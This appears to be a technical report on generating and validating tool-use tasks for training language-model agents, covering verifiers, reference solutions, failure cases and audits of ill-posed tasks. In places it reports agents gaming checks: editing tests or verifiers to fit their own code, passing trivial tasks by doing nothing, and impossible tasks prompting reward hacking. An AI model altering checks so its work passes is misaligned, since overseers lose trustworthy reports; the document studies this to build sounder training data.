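# Generating solvable multi-tool tasks with language models: reference solutions, repeated solving and ill-posed tasks

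## What a generated task contains and how it can be ill-posed

A tool-using agent is a language model that can call software functions, or tools, while it works on a request. Each tool has a name, typed inputs and an output. The model writes a call in a fixed format, ordinary software runs the function, and the result comes back to the model as text. The tools work on a database, whose contents at a given moment are called its state. Some tools only read the state, such as one that lists a customer's orders in a shop's customer-service system, while others change it, such as one that registers a return.

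*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of simulated airline and retail service, describes this setting formally. A call *a* in state *s* always produces the same new state *s′* and observation *o*. The agent never sees *s*, only the user's messages, the company's policy document and whatever the tools return. In the retail half, the database holds 500 users, 50 products and 1,000 orders, and the agent has 15 tools, seven of which write to the database.

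The environment schema describes the tools and the database's tables, fields and relations. Given a schema and some data, a language model can write requests that a customer might make and the code that grades an agent's attempts to fulfil them. Developers use these generated tasks to train and test agents. However, a request can look ordinary and still have no correct result or more than one.

### Why training needs so many graded tasks

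Many tool-using models learned by imitation: a stronger model produced worked examples and a weaker one learned to reproduce them. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, a survey of the field, describe a shift towards reinforcement learning (RL). Here the model attempts a task itself, receives a reward, and changes so that rewarded behaviour becomes more likely. In one common method, Group Relative Policy Optimization, the model makes a group of attempts at the same task, and the algorithm compares each reward with the group's average:

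A_i = (r_i − μ) / (σ + δ)

The reward of attempt *i* is r_i, the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards are μ and σ, and δ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A positive A_i makes the model more likely to repeat what it did in that attempt, and a negative A_i makes it less likely. If every attempt passes or every attempt fails, all the A_i are zero and the model learns nothing from the group. A task is therefore useful only while the model solves it in some attempts but not others, so the supply of useful tasks shrinks as the model improves.

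*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a four-week RL run by the developer Reflection with more than 100 million attempts, far more than human graders could mark. For its final run, Reflection gathered several million automatically gradable tasks across many kinds of work and kept nearly one million. Open collections needed heavy filtering by then, and vendors' tasks were good but expensive, so generating tasks in-house was the remaining way to get quality, difficulty and volume together.

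### From imitated replies to databases

The first generated material for tool use mostly simulated the tools instead of running them. In *ToolAlpaca* (2023), language models played the user, the assistant and the software that executes the tools. The model playing the software read a tool's specification and made up a plausible reply. This saves the work of building the tools, but nothing keeps track of the state. If the simulated shop confirms a return and three calls later lists the same order as merely delivered, there is no record to settle which is right. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), who built the Agent World Model environments, add in *Infinity Synthetic Environments for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* that calling a model at every step makes reinforcement learning slow and costly.

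The alternative is to write real code over a real database. Yao and colleagues designed their schemas and tools by hand, used GPT-4 to help fill the tables, and produced 165 tasks in two domains. Later systems had language models write the environments as well. *EnvSched* (2026) lists some of the resulting sets: EnvFactory with 85 environments and 953 tasks, EnvScaler with 191 environments and about 7,000 scenarios, and Agent World Model with 1,000 environments. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes a model trained partly on thousands of synthesized workplaces with verifiable tasks. Szot, Abnar and colleagues at Apple generated 458,752 tasks over 64 invented apps for *Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis* (2026).

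Imitated replies are still used and can still be useful. Szot and colleagues compared training sets on the harder test split of AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday app tasks. A 9-billion-parameter model solved 26.4% of the tasks without extra training and only 15.7% after training on ToolAlpaca's data. It solved 65.4% after training on data from SimSAT, a 2026 method that still simulates every reply, and 77.0% after training on their own database-backed data. The training sets also differ in many other ways, including task length, so the gap between the last two scores does not isolate the effect of real execution. Regardless of these scores, a real database is useful for grading because a program can inspect it after the attempt.

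### The parts of a task

Szot and colleagues define a task as a tuple of an instruction, a verifier, a starting database and an oracle program. This report uses that definition and adds the tools. The instruction is what the user wants, and the starting database is the state in which the agent begins. The reference solution (also called the oracle or gold solution) is a program or sequence of tool calls that is supposed to carry out the instruction. Its output, or the database state it leaves, is the reference answer. The verifier is code that inspects the agent's answer or the final state and returns pass or fail. The solver is any model that attempts the task, whether to produce the reference solution or to find out if the task can be done.

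Some tasks require an answer, and others require a change to the database. Answering "How much did I spend in May?" doesn't change the database, so the verifier compares a number or a string. "Cancel my subscription" requires no particular wording in the reply, so the verifier compares database states. Many requests require both, so Yao and colleagues multiply two scores, one for the final database and one for the text, each of them 0 or 1. In one of their tasks, a customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange two other items, will accept whichever saves more money, and wants to know both amounts. The agent passes if its only change to the database is the correct return and its messages contain the strings "54.04" and "41.64".

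Grading the end state lets the agent reach it through any steps in any order, even when the steps matter. Yao and colleagues point out that an agent could register the return without first asking the customer to confirm, which their policy forbids, and still pass.

Tasks that ask for an answer can leave unclear what form it should take. Reflection found that when the reference answer was 3.5 m/s, its model judges were inconsistent about accepting 3.51 m/s or 351 cm/s. It rewrote such questions to state units, precision and constants. Szot and colleagues mostly avoid the issue because they prompt the generating model to write requests for action rather than questions.

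### A return with two readings

Consider a customer with three orders.

| Order | Price | Placed | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | $40 | 12 May | delivered |
| 102 | $70 | 12 May | delivered |
| 103 | $25 | 14 May | pending |

The agent has two tools. `list_orders()` returns all the rows above, in order of their numbers. `return_order(id)` sets an order's status to "return requested", and works only if the order is delivered. A language model looks at the schema and writes the instruction "Return my latest order." It then writes a reference solution and a verifier:

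```python
def solve():
    delivered = [o for o in list_orders() if o["status"] == "delivered"]
    latest = max(delivered, key=lambda o: o["placed"])
    return_order(latest["id"])

def verify(before, after):
    return after[101]["status"] == "return requested"
```

The program runs without error, and the verifier correctly rejects the starting database and accepts the one the program produces. But the instruction is ambiguous. If "latest" covers all orders, it means 103, which is pending and can't be returned with any permitted call. If it covers only the orders that the customer could return, 101 and 102 tie. The program chose 101 because Python's `max` picks the first of several equal items, and 101 comes first in the list. A customer who meant the $70 order gets $40 back, and an agent fails if it returns 102 or stops to ask which order the customer means.

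Moving order 102 to 13 May would break the tie but leave the reading on which the customer means 103. Teaching the verifier to accept either return would spare agents that choose 102 and still fail the one that asks. The cleaner repair is to the wording: "Of the two delivered orders I placed on 12 May, return the more expensive one." The code then becomes:

```python
def solve():
    may_12 = [o for o in list_orders()
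              if o["status"] == "delivered" and o["placed"] == "05-12"]
    target = max(may_12, key=lambda o: o["price"])
    return_order(target["id"])

def verify(before, after):
    expected = deepcopy(before)
    expected[102]["status"] = "return requested"
    return after == expected
```

The new verifier builds the expected final state and checks that nothing else has changed. The repaired task is solvable, meaning that some sequence of permitted calls fulfils the instruction using only information the agent can obtain. It is also well-posed, meaning that it is solvable and its instruction determines which results count as correct.

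### Seven kinds of failure

Small changes to the example produce the faults found in generated tasks. A false negative is a correct attempt marked as failed, or an attempt that could not succeed because the task is broken. A false positive is an incorrect attempt marked as passed.

| Failure | Version of the order task | Effect on grading |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible | "Return order 103", and the verifier expects a return | Every attempt fails |
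| Solvable only with hidden information | "Return the order I was unhappy with"; the reference program contains the number 102, and neither the tools nor the user supply it | Agents pass only by guessing |
| Ambiguous | "Return my latest order"; the verifier expects 101 | Defensible attempts fail |
| Wrong reference answer | Repaired wording, but the program takes the lower price and the verifier expects 101 | Correct attempts fail and wrong ones pass |
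| Verifier too strict | Repaired wording, but the verifier also compares the log of tool calls | An agent that lists the orders twice fails |
| Verifier too lenient | Repaired wording, but the verifier looks only at order 102 | An agent that returns 101 as well passes |
| Trivial | "Return order 103", and the verifier expects an unchanged database | An agent that does nothing passes |

Tasks are often impossible because of their environment rather than their wording. Reflection dropped web-search questions whose answers were on pages that its search tool could not open. Besides wasting computing time, impossible questions can, according to Reflection, lead a model to hack the grading.

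Hidden information is harder to notice, because the reference solution conceals it. In the system of Szot and colleagues, the model that writes the reference program sees the entire starting database, so the program can contain an identifier that an agent would have to look up. Usually this does no harm, since a search tool will find the same identifier. It becomes a fault when no tool returns it. (Some generators withhold a detail on purpose and let the agent ask the user for it, which is a different design.)

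Instructions are often ambiguous in details that their author never thought of as choices. Yao and colleagues give the example of the payment method. If the instruction doesn't name one, the simulated user may choose different ones in different runs, which changes the final database. They rewrote each instruction after trial runs until they believed it allowed only one outcome. They ran each retail task more than 40 times and inspected the tasks with low success rates. The audit checklist in *Gym-Anything* (2026), a system that turns ordinary software into agent environments, has a good practical test for this fault: are there two correct approaches of which only one would earn points? For programming tasks, Reflection also has an agent write the alternative solution, where practical, to show that the verifier rejects it.

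The same verifier can reject some correct solutions and accept some wrong ones. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) recommends that a state check accept every end state a successful agent could reach, and that it also cover the parts of the state that the task should leave unchanged. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) describes a desktop task with a check that is too lenient. The user wants the shortest walking route, but the check covers only the waypoints, so a driving route would earn credit.

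Trivial tasks, which an agent can pass by doing nothing, have survived review. The airline tasks of τ-bench include requests that the agent should refuse, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, so the correct final state is the same as the starting state. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that returns empty responses passes 38% of the airline tasks, more than an agent built on GPT-4o. Refusals can be worth testing, but an unchanged database is poor evidence that the agent refused.

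How common such faults are depends a great deal on the pipeline. *Autonomous Continual Learning for Environment Adaptation of Computer-Use Agents* (2026) reports an inspection of 144 tasks generated by its training system, of which eight (under 6%) were judged invalid, mostly because of ambiguity, missing information or missing functions. Invalid tasks can still make up a much larger share of an agent's failures. Suppose an agent solves nine in ten of the 136 valid tasks and none of the eight invalid ones. It then fails about 22 tasks, and more than a third of those failures are due to invalid tasks rather than the agent's ability.

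### What repeated attempts can reveal

Running the reference solution is a quick way to catch some of these faults. For its terminal tasks, Reflection required the reference script to score 1 in all five runs and a script that does nothing to score 0 in all five. *Occamy-1.0* (2026) describes a similar check that also requires deliberately bad executions to score lower than the reference. The first version of the order task would pass both of Reflection's tests, because the reference program implements only one reading of the task and running it again doesn't reveal the others.

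Fresh attempts might. The simplest statistic is the pass rate, the share of attempts that the verifier passes: c/n for c passes in n attempts. A related one, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts passes. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) gives an unbiased estimate of it from n attempts, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items out of a:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

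Yao and colleagues introduced a stricter measure, pass^k, which is the chance that all k attempts pass. They estimate it as C(c, k) / C(n, k). GPT-4o passed about 61% of the retail tasks on a single try, but its pass^8 was about 25%.

A repeated-solving filter keeps a task only if enough of several attempts pass or agree, and its results depend on which statistic it uses. Suppose solvers given "Return my latest order" choose between 101 and 102 with equal probability, and only 101 passes. With four attempts, the chance of at least one pass is 1 − (1/2)⁴, or about 94%, so a rule that requires a single success will nearly always keep the task. The chance that all four pass is about 6%. In training, a task with two passes in a group of four appears to have ideal difficulty. By the formula above, the attempts that returned 101 get an A_i of about +1 and those that returned 102 get about −1, so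 the model learns an arbitrary preference for 101.

The opposite mistake is to discard good tasks because they are hard. Reflection discarded terminal tasks that a strong model failed in all of k attempts, though it acknowledged that repeated failure does not prove a task impossible. For mathematics and science, it also discarded questions on which a strong model did worse than a weak one, because the reference answer is then more likely to be wrong.

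Attempts can also be compared with each other instead of with a reference. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) introduced this idea to improve answers, not to filter data. The method samples many lines of reasoning from one model and takes the most frequent final answer. With 40 samples, the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B on a set of school mathematics problems rose from 56.5% to 74.4%. The method assumes that correct lines of reasoning agree on their final answer more often than incorrect ones do. It also needs answers that a program can match, such as numbers or final database states, rather than free-text replies. Weighting the votes by the model's own probabilities did no better than a plain count, because the model assigned similar probabilities to right and wrong solutions.

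Later developers used this agreement, called self-consistency, to test the data. As one of its checks, Reflection had several independent solvers answer each question again and accepted the question only if they agreed. In a pipeline for science questions, it also examined how the answers differed. Several attempts that give the same answer, but not the reference answer, suggest that the reference is wrong, while rejected attempts that make sense on another reading suggest that the question is ambiguous.

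On the order task, a four-to-four split between 101 and 102 would reveal the ambiguity, but the solvers may not split. Filtering for delivered orders and taking the `max` by date is an obvious way to write the program, and one model could easily do so in all eight attempts. All eight would then return order 101, matching the reference answer, and the filter would record a perfect pass rate. This is a correlated error, in which the task writer, the solver and the checker all make the same mistake, so their agreement hides it.

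Reflection used one family of models both to write its office tasks and to judge them during writing. It then checked the tasks that family had accepted with a model from a different family, using three votes on five classes of defect, and about 42% passed. Some of the rejected tasks may have been sound, since the second judge can err too.

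## Self-Challenging Agents: testing a task with a solution and with deliberate failures

A reference solution that passes shows that the verifier accepts one program, but the verifier might also accept wrong ones. Zhou, Levine and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Challenging Language Model Agents*, had the task writer also supply wrong solutions, and discarded the task if the verifier accepted any of them. They labelled attempts by hand to see which faults each check had removed. One fault, instructions that leave out something the agent needs, survived all the checks.

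### How the challenger builds a task

The method uses a language model in two roles. As the challenger it writes tasks, and as the executor it attempts them and learns from the results. For the retail half of τ-bench, the challenger's prompt contains the tool descriptions, one complete example task and a customer's ID. The challenger calls the tools to look up that customer's details and orders. It then writes a task in a format that Zhou and colleagues call Code-as-Task, which has four parts:

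- an instruction in plain English, which tells a simulated customer what to ask for;
- a verification function, which serves as the verifier;
- an example solution, written as tool calls;
- three failure cases, also tool calls, which come close to the goal but get something wrong.

In the example task for the airline half, the customer wants to change a booking. One failure case cancels the booking, and another changes it but uses the wrong payment method.

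A checker then runs the code on a freshly reset database. Apart from the handling of errors, its rule amounts to this:

```python
def keep(instruction, verify, solution, failures):
    def passes(program):
        db = fresh_database()
        program(db)
        return verify(db)
    return passes(solution) and not any(passes(f) for f in failures)
```

If the code crashes or one of the conditions doesn't hold, the checker returns the error and the challenger revises the task. The function never uses its first argument, the instruction, so the task would still pass with a completely different instruction.

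### What each check removes

Zhou and colleagues compared four ways of generating retail tasks, all with Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters. The simplest was their baseline, Proposer-Agent-Evaluator (PAE), an earlier system that writes only instructions. It writes them from the tool documentation, without exploring the database, and uses the same model to judge whether an attempt succeeded.

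| What the model writes | Condition for keeping the task | Share kept | Main remaining fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction only (PAE) | no code to check | – | Ambiguous or impossible requests |
| Instruction and verifier | The verifier runs | 47.7% | Impossible requests |
| The same, plus a solution | The solution passes | 9.5% | Lenient verifiers |
| The same, plus three failure cases | The solution passes and every failure case fails | 5.2% | Incomplete instructions |

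For each variant, they took 50 tasks that had passed the filter and collected 50 attempts by Llama-3.1-8B. One author read each attempt and decided whether the reward was right. The labelling took about eight hours.

PAE's tasks produced many false negatives. In one task, the agent has to look for pending orders, return "some items" from any that turn out to be delivered, and exchange the rest. No particular result would count as correct. Adding a verifier helped only marginally, because the model also made up facts when it wrote the verifier. For example, one verifier looks up an order that doesn't exist.

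Requiring a passing solution removed many of these impossible tasks. A program can't return an order that isn't in the database, so no legitimate solution passes the verifier. But false positives became more common. In one task that passed this filter, the customer wants to exchange a steel water bottle for a glass one, and the verifier checks only that the order's status has changed to "item modified". An agent that swaps the bottle for the wrong product passes. Some other verifiers accepted agents that had done nothing.

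### Why a passing solution favours lenient verifiers

According to Zhou and colleagues, the filter made lenient verifiers common, though they were not especially common among the raw proposals. A weak model often gets its solution slightly wrong, and the filter then keeps the task only if the verifier is lenient enough to accept the flawed solution.

The size of the effect is easy to work out. Let ℓ be the share of proposals with a lenient verifier, a the chance that a solution passes a lenient verifier, and b the chance that it passes a strict one. After the filter, the lenient share is

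ℓa / (ℓa + (1 − ℓ)b)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5% of verifiers are lenient, and that 60% of solutions pass lenient verifiers but only 7% pass strict ones. Among the tasks whose solutions pass, the share with lenient verifiers is then about 31%. If the model passed its own strict verifiers half the time, that share would be only about 6%. The problem should therefore be worst when the model writing the tasks is weak. *Tool-R0* (2026), a later system in which a model generates its own tool-use tasks, fits this pattern. Some low-quality tasks get past its checks, but fewer do with stronger base models.

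The failure cases help catch lenient verifiers. If one of the three wrong programs exchanges the bottle for the wrong product, the status check accepts it, so the checker rejects the task. A safeguard that takes less work is to run the verifier on the untouched database, as the task generator SynthAPI does. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) likewise regenerates a verifier that accepts the starting state. But that test would miss the flaw in the water-bottle verifier, which correctly rejects an agent that does nothing and can only be caught with a nearly correct solution.

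Zhou and colleagues found that the failure cases eliminated false positives, but the sample was only 50 attempts. Zero false positives in 50 attempts is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of up to about 6%. The error rate among passing attempts could be higher, because only a passing attempt can be a false positive. If ten of the 50 attempts passed, for example, the data would be compatible with up to about a quarter of passes being wrong.

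Three failure cases also cover only the mistakes that the challenger came up with. In the order task from the previous section, one faulty verifier checks only order 102. A failure case that returns both 101 and 102 would expose it, but cases that return 101 alone, cancel 103 or do nothing would not. I expect the verifier and the failure cases to share gaps, since a model that leaves side effects out of the verifier may well leave them out of the failure cases too.

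One way around this is to generate the failures automatically. *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026) describes tests in which a program altered correct outputs, for example by changing a deeply nested field or swapping in the output from a different scenario. The task checkers rejected all 28,808 invalid outputs. This is much better coverage than three hand-picked mistakes, but it only tests whether the checkers reject outputs that differ from the reference. If the reference itself is wrong, an equally strict checker would reject correct outputs.

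Failure cases don't reveal the opposite fault, an over-strict verifier, because a wrong attempt should be rejected anyway, even if the rule it breaks is unjustified. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *VerifierBench* that verifiers written by 19 recent models rejected valid solutions more often than they accepted wrong ones.

### Incomplete instructions

A large share of the attempts on fully filtered tasks were still false negatives. Zhou and colleagues give the example "Help me return one of my latest orders", where the verifier expects one particular order. In another task, the customer wants to return a thermostat with a given item number, but the instruction contains nothing that identifies the account, such as a name or email address. The challenger had the account ID in its prompt and could name the order directly in its solution, but the agent has to get that information from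 a simulated customer who doesn't have it.

A processing step may have contributed to this. After generation, Zhou and colleagues removed order numbers from the retail instructions so that the agent would have to find the order in the customer's account. This is sensible if the remaining description identifies a single order, but otherwise it makes a complete instruction incomplete after the checks have run. The thermostat request may be an example, since it refers to "the order" without saying which, although Zhou and colleagues attribute the failure to the missing account details.

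The failure cases can even make an ambiguous task look better. Suppose the instruction is "Return my latest order", orders 101 and 102 have the same date, and the verifier expects 101. An obvious failure case is to return 102. The verifier rejects it, and the checker counts the rejection as a sign that the verifier works, even though returning 102 is a defensible reading of the request. More failure cases of the same kind wouldn't help, because none of them tests whether the instruction gives a reason to accept 101 and reject 102. Zhou and colleagues left this as an open problem.

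### Did the tasks improve the agent?

In the self-improvement experiments, Llama-3.1-8B wrote the tasks, attempted them and learned from its own attempts. Zhou and colleagues used 800 tasks and 12,000 attempts, in two environments from τ-bench and two from M³ToolEval, a benchmark that tests calculation with tools and navigation through synthetic web pages. The table gives the share of test tasks solved on a single try.

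| Environment | Before training | After PAE | After Self-Challenging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation | 20.3% | 27.6% | 31.8% |
| Web browsing | 16.2% | 14.0% | 44.9% |
| Retail | 8.9% | 9.8% | 13.0% |
| Airline | 2.5% | 0.0% | 4.2% |
| Average | 12.0% | 12.9% | 23.5% |

The average nearly doubled, while the baseline hardly changed. But more than 60% of the gain comes from web browsing, where the challenger's prompt asks only for an instruction and an expected answer. The database verifiers and near-miss failures matter most in retail and airline, where the gains were 4.1 and 1.7 points. The airline figure is very noisy because Zhou and colleagues had removed the 40% of airline tasks that an agent passes by doing nothing, leaving about 30 tasks with four attempts each. The rise from 2.5% to 4.2% therefore means five passes instead of three.

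The training results are better evidence for the method as a whole than for the failure cases. PAE differs from Self-Challenging in three ways: it doesn't explore, it has no verifier code and it uses a model as judge. Zhou and colleagues didn't test the effect of the failure cases directly by training an agent on tasks filtered with a solution but without failure cases.

The training method also affects which errors matter. For these results they used rejection fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate its successful attempts. The loss for a single attempt is

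L = −R · Σ_t log π(a_t | history)

where R is the reward (0 or 1) and π(a_t | history) is the probability that the model gave to its action at step *t*. When R is 0 the whole term disappears. A false negative therefore wastes an attempt but doesn't push the model away from correct behaviour. A false positive is worse, since the model learns to copy a mistake. Under Group Relative Policy Optimization, false negatives do teach the wrong thing, as when the model learned to prefer order 101. Incomplete instructions may have been less harmful in these experiments than they would be in a typical run today.

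The verifiers mattered less when a stronger teacher was available. The 8-billion-parameter model reached 32.2% after imitating Llama-3.1-70B's attempts at the Self-Challenging tasks, and 30.1% after imitating its attempts at PAE's tasks. These runs used all of the teacher's attempts, and keeping only those that passed lowered the result to 27.8%. Zhou and colleagues think that failed attempts by a strong model contain useful reasoning about mistakes. Some of the failed attempts may also have been correct attempts at broken tasks.

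Zhou and colleagues also compared their tasks with higher-quality "oracle" tasks, in the calculation environment only. They wrote five seed tasks for each domain, and Llama-3.1-8B generated similar ones from detailed documentation of the tools. The same model then attempted each task 16 times. The researchers kept a task if between 25% and 50% of the attempts agreed, used the shared answer as the reference, and inspected tasks by hand throughout. With 800 tasks of each kind and identical settings, training on the oracle tasks gave better results. This shows that their original tasks could be improved, but it doesn't measure the gap to tasks written by people, because the model wrote most of the oracle tasks.

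### What filtering does to variety

If a filter discards 95% of proposals, the remaining tasks may all be similar. Zhou and colleagues checked this by comparing the lengths of the example solutions before and after filtering. The lengths became more uniform when Llama-3.1-8B was the challenger, but their distribution changed little with Llama-3.1-70B. They conclude that the filter removes poor proposals typical of weak models and preserves the variety of valid ones.

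I think this is too generous for the smaller model. The filter keeps tasks that the challenger can solve in code, and each additional call is another chance to make a mistake. If every call were right half the time, a valid task would pass in 50% of cases if its solution took one call, but in only about 6% if it took four. Solution length is also a crude measure of variety, because a hundred returns and a hundred cancellations could have the same lengths.

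Task variety seems to affect what the agent learns. In the calculation environment, more attempts at the same 200 tasks raised the success rate on those tasks but slightly lowered it on the test set. With 800 tasks, more attempts raised both rates.

### What later models and audits add

Llama-3.1-8B dates from 2024 and was weak at this kind of work even then. *BehaviorPilot* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen3-8B, a newer model of about the same size, solves 41.2% of the retail tasks in τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, without further training, and 60.5% after training on the paper's synthetic tasks. The benchmarks differ, so these scores can't be compared directly with the earlier ones, but the survival rates of 9.5% and 5.2% are almost certainly a poor guide to current task writers.

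Incomplete instructions remain a problem in later work. In *SETA*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) generated more than 4,500 command-line tasks with Claude Opus 4.6, a far stronger model. For every task, all the tests had to fail before any work was done and pass after the reference solution was run. Tests still enforced conventions that the instructions never mentioned. One task asks for a script that archives some projects and writes a report with details including the number archived successfully. The tests require a field called `archived_successfully`, but all five attempts by GPT-5.4 called it `successfully_archived`. The reference solution passes because the same agent wrote it and the tests.

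Shen and colleagues asked the agent to review its own instruction for ambiguity, but this consistently failed. They succeeded with a separate judge that had no memory of how the task was made and was given the instruction, the tests and the logs of failed attempts. It found 94 design flaws, in around 2% of tasks. But it checked only tasks that every attempt had failed, so it would miss an incomplete instruction if agents sometimes guessed the missing details correctly.

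Other audits found similar faults. For *Scaling the Scaling Logic* (2026), people checked 100 families of logic tasks generated by OpenAI's o4-mini and found problems in 15. In five of these, three validators agreed with one another but contradicted the instruction. *X-Coder* (2026) reports that, of 150 synthetic programming tasks checked, 90.0% were well defined and 87.3% had a correct reference solution.

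*What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) extends the false-negative and false-positive labelling most thoroughly, applying it to tasks that a model didn't write. The paper audits SWE-Gym, a collection of bug reports from GitHub paired with hidden tests. SWE-Gym had admitted a task if the original code failed the tests and the known fix passed them. The audit added the reverse of a failure case, in which an agent writes a different fix that also follows the report and the tests should accept it. In 55% of the 2,001 tasks judged, the tests rejected a reasonable alternative. Models still judged whether an alternative was reasonable, but they came from two families, and the rejections were found by running the code.

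They then measured how the errors affect training, using a 9-billion-parameter model and Group Relative Policy Optimization. Training on audited tasks gave scores 2.4 and 2.7 points higher on two benchmarks than training on the same number of original tasks of matched difficulty. False positives were also common, at 26.1% of distinct passing patches. Turning confirmed wrong patches into new tests didn't detectably change the benchmark scores, but the new tests caught only about a quarter of the false positives, so this doesn't show that false positives are harmless. These false positives were also subtler than those of Zhou and colleagues, where a verifier might accept an agent that had done nothing.

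The auditors repaired tasks where they could by adding the missing requirement to the description. On average, the untrained model then passed about two more of its eight attempts at each repaired task. On one task, adding a single sentence raised the number of passes from zero to seven.

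## DeepSeek-V3.2 and SynthAPI: programs that solve the task and programs that check it

In Self-Challenging Agents, the task writer had to supply wrong solutions as well as a correct one. Two much larger pipelines require only a correct solution, and then have a model attempt the finished tasks. DeepSeek used one to train DeepSeek-V3.2, released in December 2025. Researchers at Apple built the other, SynthAPI, to find out which kinds of generated data help an agent most. When a solution fails its verifier, DeepSeek's agent edits the code until the solution passes, whereas SynthAPI discards the task.

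### How DeepSeek's agent builds a task

DeepSeek (2025) trained the model on about 85,000 agent tasks. Most of these use real software, such as web search or a code repository. For 4,417 of them, which DeepSeek calls general-agent tasks, a task-building agent created the environment as well as the request. It starts from a category, such as planning a trip, in a sandbox (an isolated computer) with a command line and a search tool. It then works through five steps:

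1. It generates data or retrieves it from the internet, and stores it in a database.
2. It writes tools for the task, each of them a function.
3. It proposes a simple task, and writes a solution function and a verification function in Python.
4. It runs the solution and checks the result with the verification function. If the result fails, the agent edits one of the functions and tries again.
5. It makes the task harder and updates both functions, adding tools if the existing ones no longer suffice.

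The agent repeats the last two steps, which helps explain how a model can write tasks that it would usually fail. In each round it starts with working code and has to handle one more condition, whereas a solver has to handle all the conditions at once with no code to start from.

### Why the solution may call only the tools

DeepSeek allows the solution function to call the tools and perform logical computations, but not to call other functions or read the database directly.

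Without this rule, a solution could depend on data that no agent can reach. Suppose the hotel table has a price column, but none of the tools returns prices. A solution with direct access could find the cheapest hotel in one query, and the verifier would accept it, but an agent could only guess. Under DeepSeek's rule, the task-building agent runs into the missing tool while it is still building the task and can add it. A passing solution is then evidence that some sequence of permitted calls leads to a result that the verifier accepts.

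However, the rule restricts only what the program calls. The agent that writes the program also filled the database, so it may already know that the cheapest hotel is the Lakeside Inn. A solution function that simply submits "Lakeside Inn" uses only a permitted tool and passes. DeepSeek describes no check for such hard-coded answers. To show that an agent could find the answer, the program would have to compute it from the request and the tools' outputs.

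### Finding a trip plan and checking one

DeepSeek describes these tasks as hard to solve but easy to verify, and gives a trip-planning task as an example. The user wants a three-day trip from Hangzhou without visiting any city, hotel, restaurant or attraction twice. Everything must be in the city where the user stays that day. On the second day, the other conditions depend on the price of the hotel:

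| Hotel price per night | Restaurants | Attraction ticket |
|---|---|---|
| 800 CNY or more | Under 350 CNY in total, both rated at least 4.0 | Under 120 CNY |
| 500–800 CNY | At least one rated 4.0 or higher | Under 180 CNY |
| 200–500 CNY | At least one rated 3.2 or higher | No limit |

The agent has 14 tools for looking things up, such as one that lists a city's hotels, and one for submitting the plan. Each day of the plan names a city, a hotel, two restaurants and an attraction. If the database held ten cities with ten hotels, ten restaurants and ten attractions each, there would be about 500 trillion plans with three different cities and no repeated restaurant. Checking one of them takes 15 lookups and a few comparisons. The code for the second day's conditions could be as short as this:

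```python
def check_day_two(hotel, lunch, dinner, attraction):
    ratings = [lunch.rating, dinner.rating]
    if hotel.price >= 800:
        return (lunch.price + dinner.price < 350
                and min(ratings) >= 4.0 and attraction.ticket < 120)
    if hotel.price >= 500:
        return max(ratings) >= 4.0 and attraction.ticket < 180
    if hotel.price >= 200:
        return max(ratings) >= 3.2
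    return True
```

A verifier of this kind accepts any plan that meets the conditions, so an agent can choose a different hotel from the one in the reference solution and still pass. The verifier also doesn't have to find a plan itself, so a mistake in the solution's search won't necessarily affect it.

The trip task is easier than the number of plans suggests, though. A solver can choose a hotel for 200–500 CNY and then needs only one restaurant with a rating of 3.2. The other days have no price or rating conditions. If the database contains such a hotel, a short program can find a valid plan without trying many combinations. Conditions that connected the days, such as a budget for the whole trip, would make the search harder and add only a line to the verifier.

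Whoever writes the code also has to decide cases that the request leaves unclear. A hotel at exactly 500 CNY belongs to two of the price ranges, and one at 180 CNY belongs to none. The version above applies the stricter rule at 500 CNY and no rule at 180 CNY. Another author might end the function with `return False`, and an agent that chose the 180 CNY hotel would then fail. Running the solution function wouldn't reveal this unless it picked a hotel outside all the ranges.

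### Editing until two programs agree

In outline, DeepSeek's repair rule is a loop:

```python
while not verify(solve(tools)):
    solve, verify = revise(solve, verify)
```

The agent that revises the programs can read the instruction, but the condition for stopping doesn't depend on the instruction. In the repaired order task from the first section, the customer wants to return the more expensive of two delivered orders. If the solution mistakenly returns order 101 and the verifier correctly expects 102, the mismatch reveals an error. The agent can end the loop by correcting the solution, which makes the task sound, or by changing the verifier to expect 101, which leaves the task with a wrong reference answer that nothing in the code contradicts.

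Repairing pairs that disagree can yield more sound tasks than discarding them, but it can also turn detectable errors into hidden ones. Suppose a tenth of the solutions and a tenth of the verifiers are wrong, independently of each other, and a single wrong function always causes a disagreement. Then 81% of the pairs are right, 18% contain one wrong function and 1% contain two. Discarding every pair that disagrees leaves 81 sound tasks per hundred proposals and at most one wrong task. If the agent instead repairs every disagreement, but in a quarter of them edits the function that was right, about 95 tasks per hundred proposals are sound and up to 5.5% are wrong.

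*Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune, 2026) gives some evidence of how often an agent makes such edits, though in engineering software rather than tool tasks. It examines 249 runs in which an agent wrote a simulation program, tested it, and submitted code that failed an independent evaluation. In 28.5% of these runs the agent's tests shared an error with its code, and in 12.0% the agent changed a test, or its reading of the result, to fit the code. The rates among all submissions would be lower, because this sample includes only failures. Three language models labeled each run, but they gave identical sets of labels in only 104 cases, and a fourth model decided the rest.

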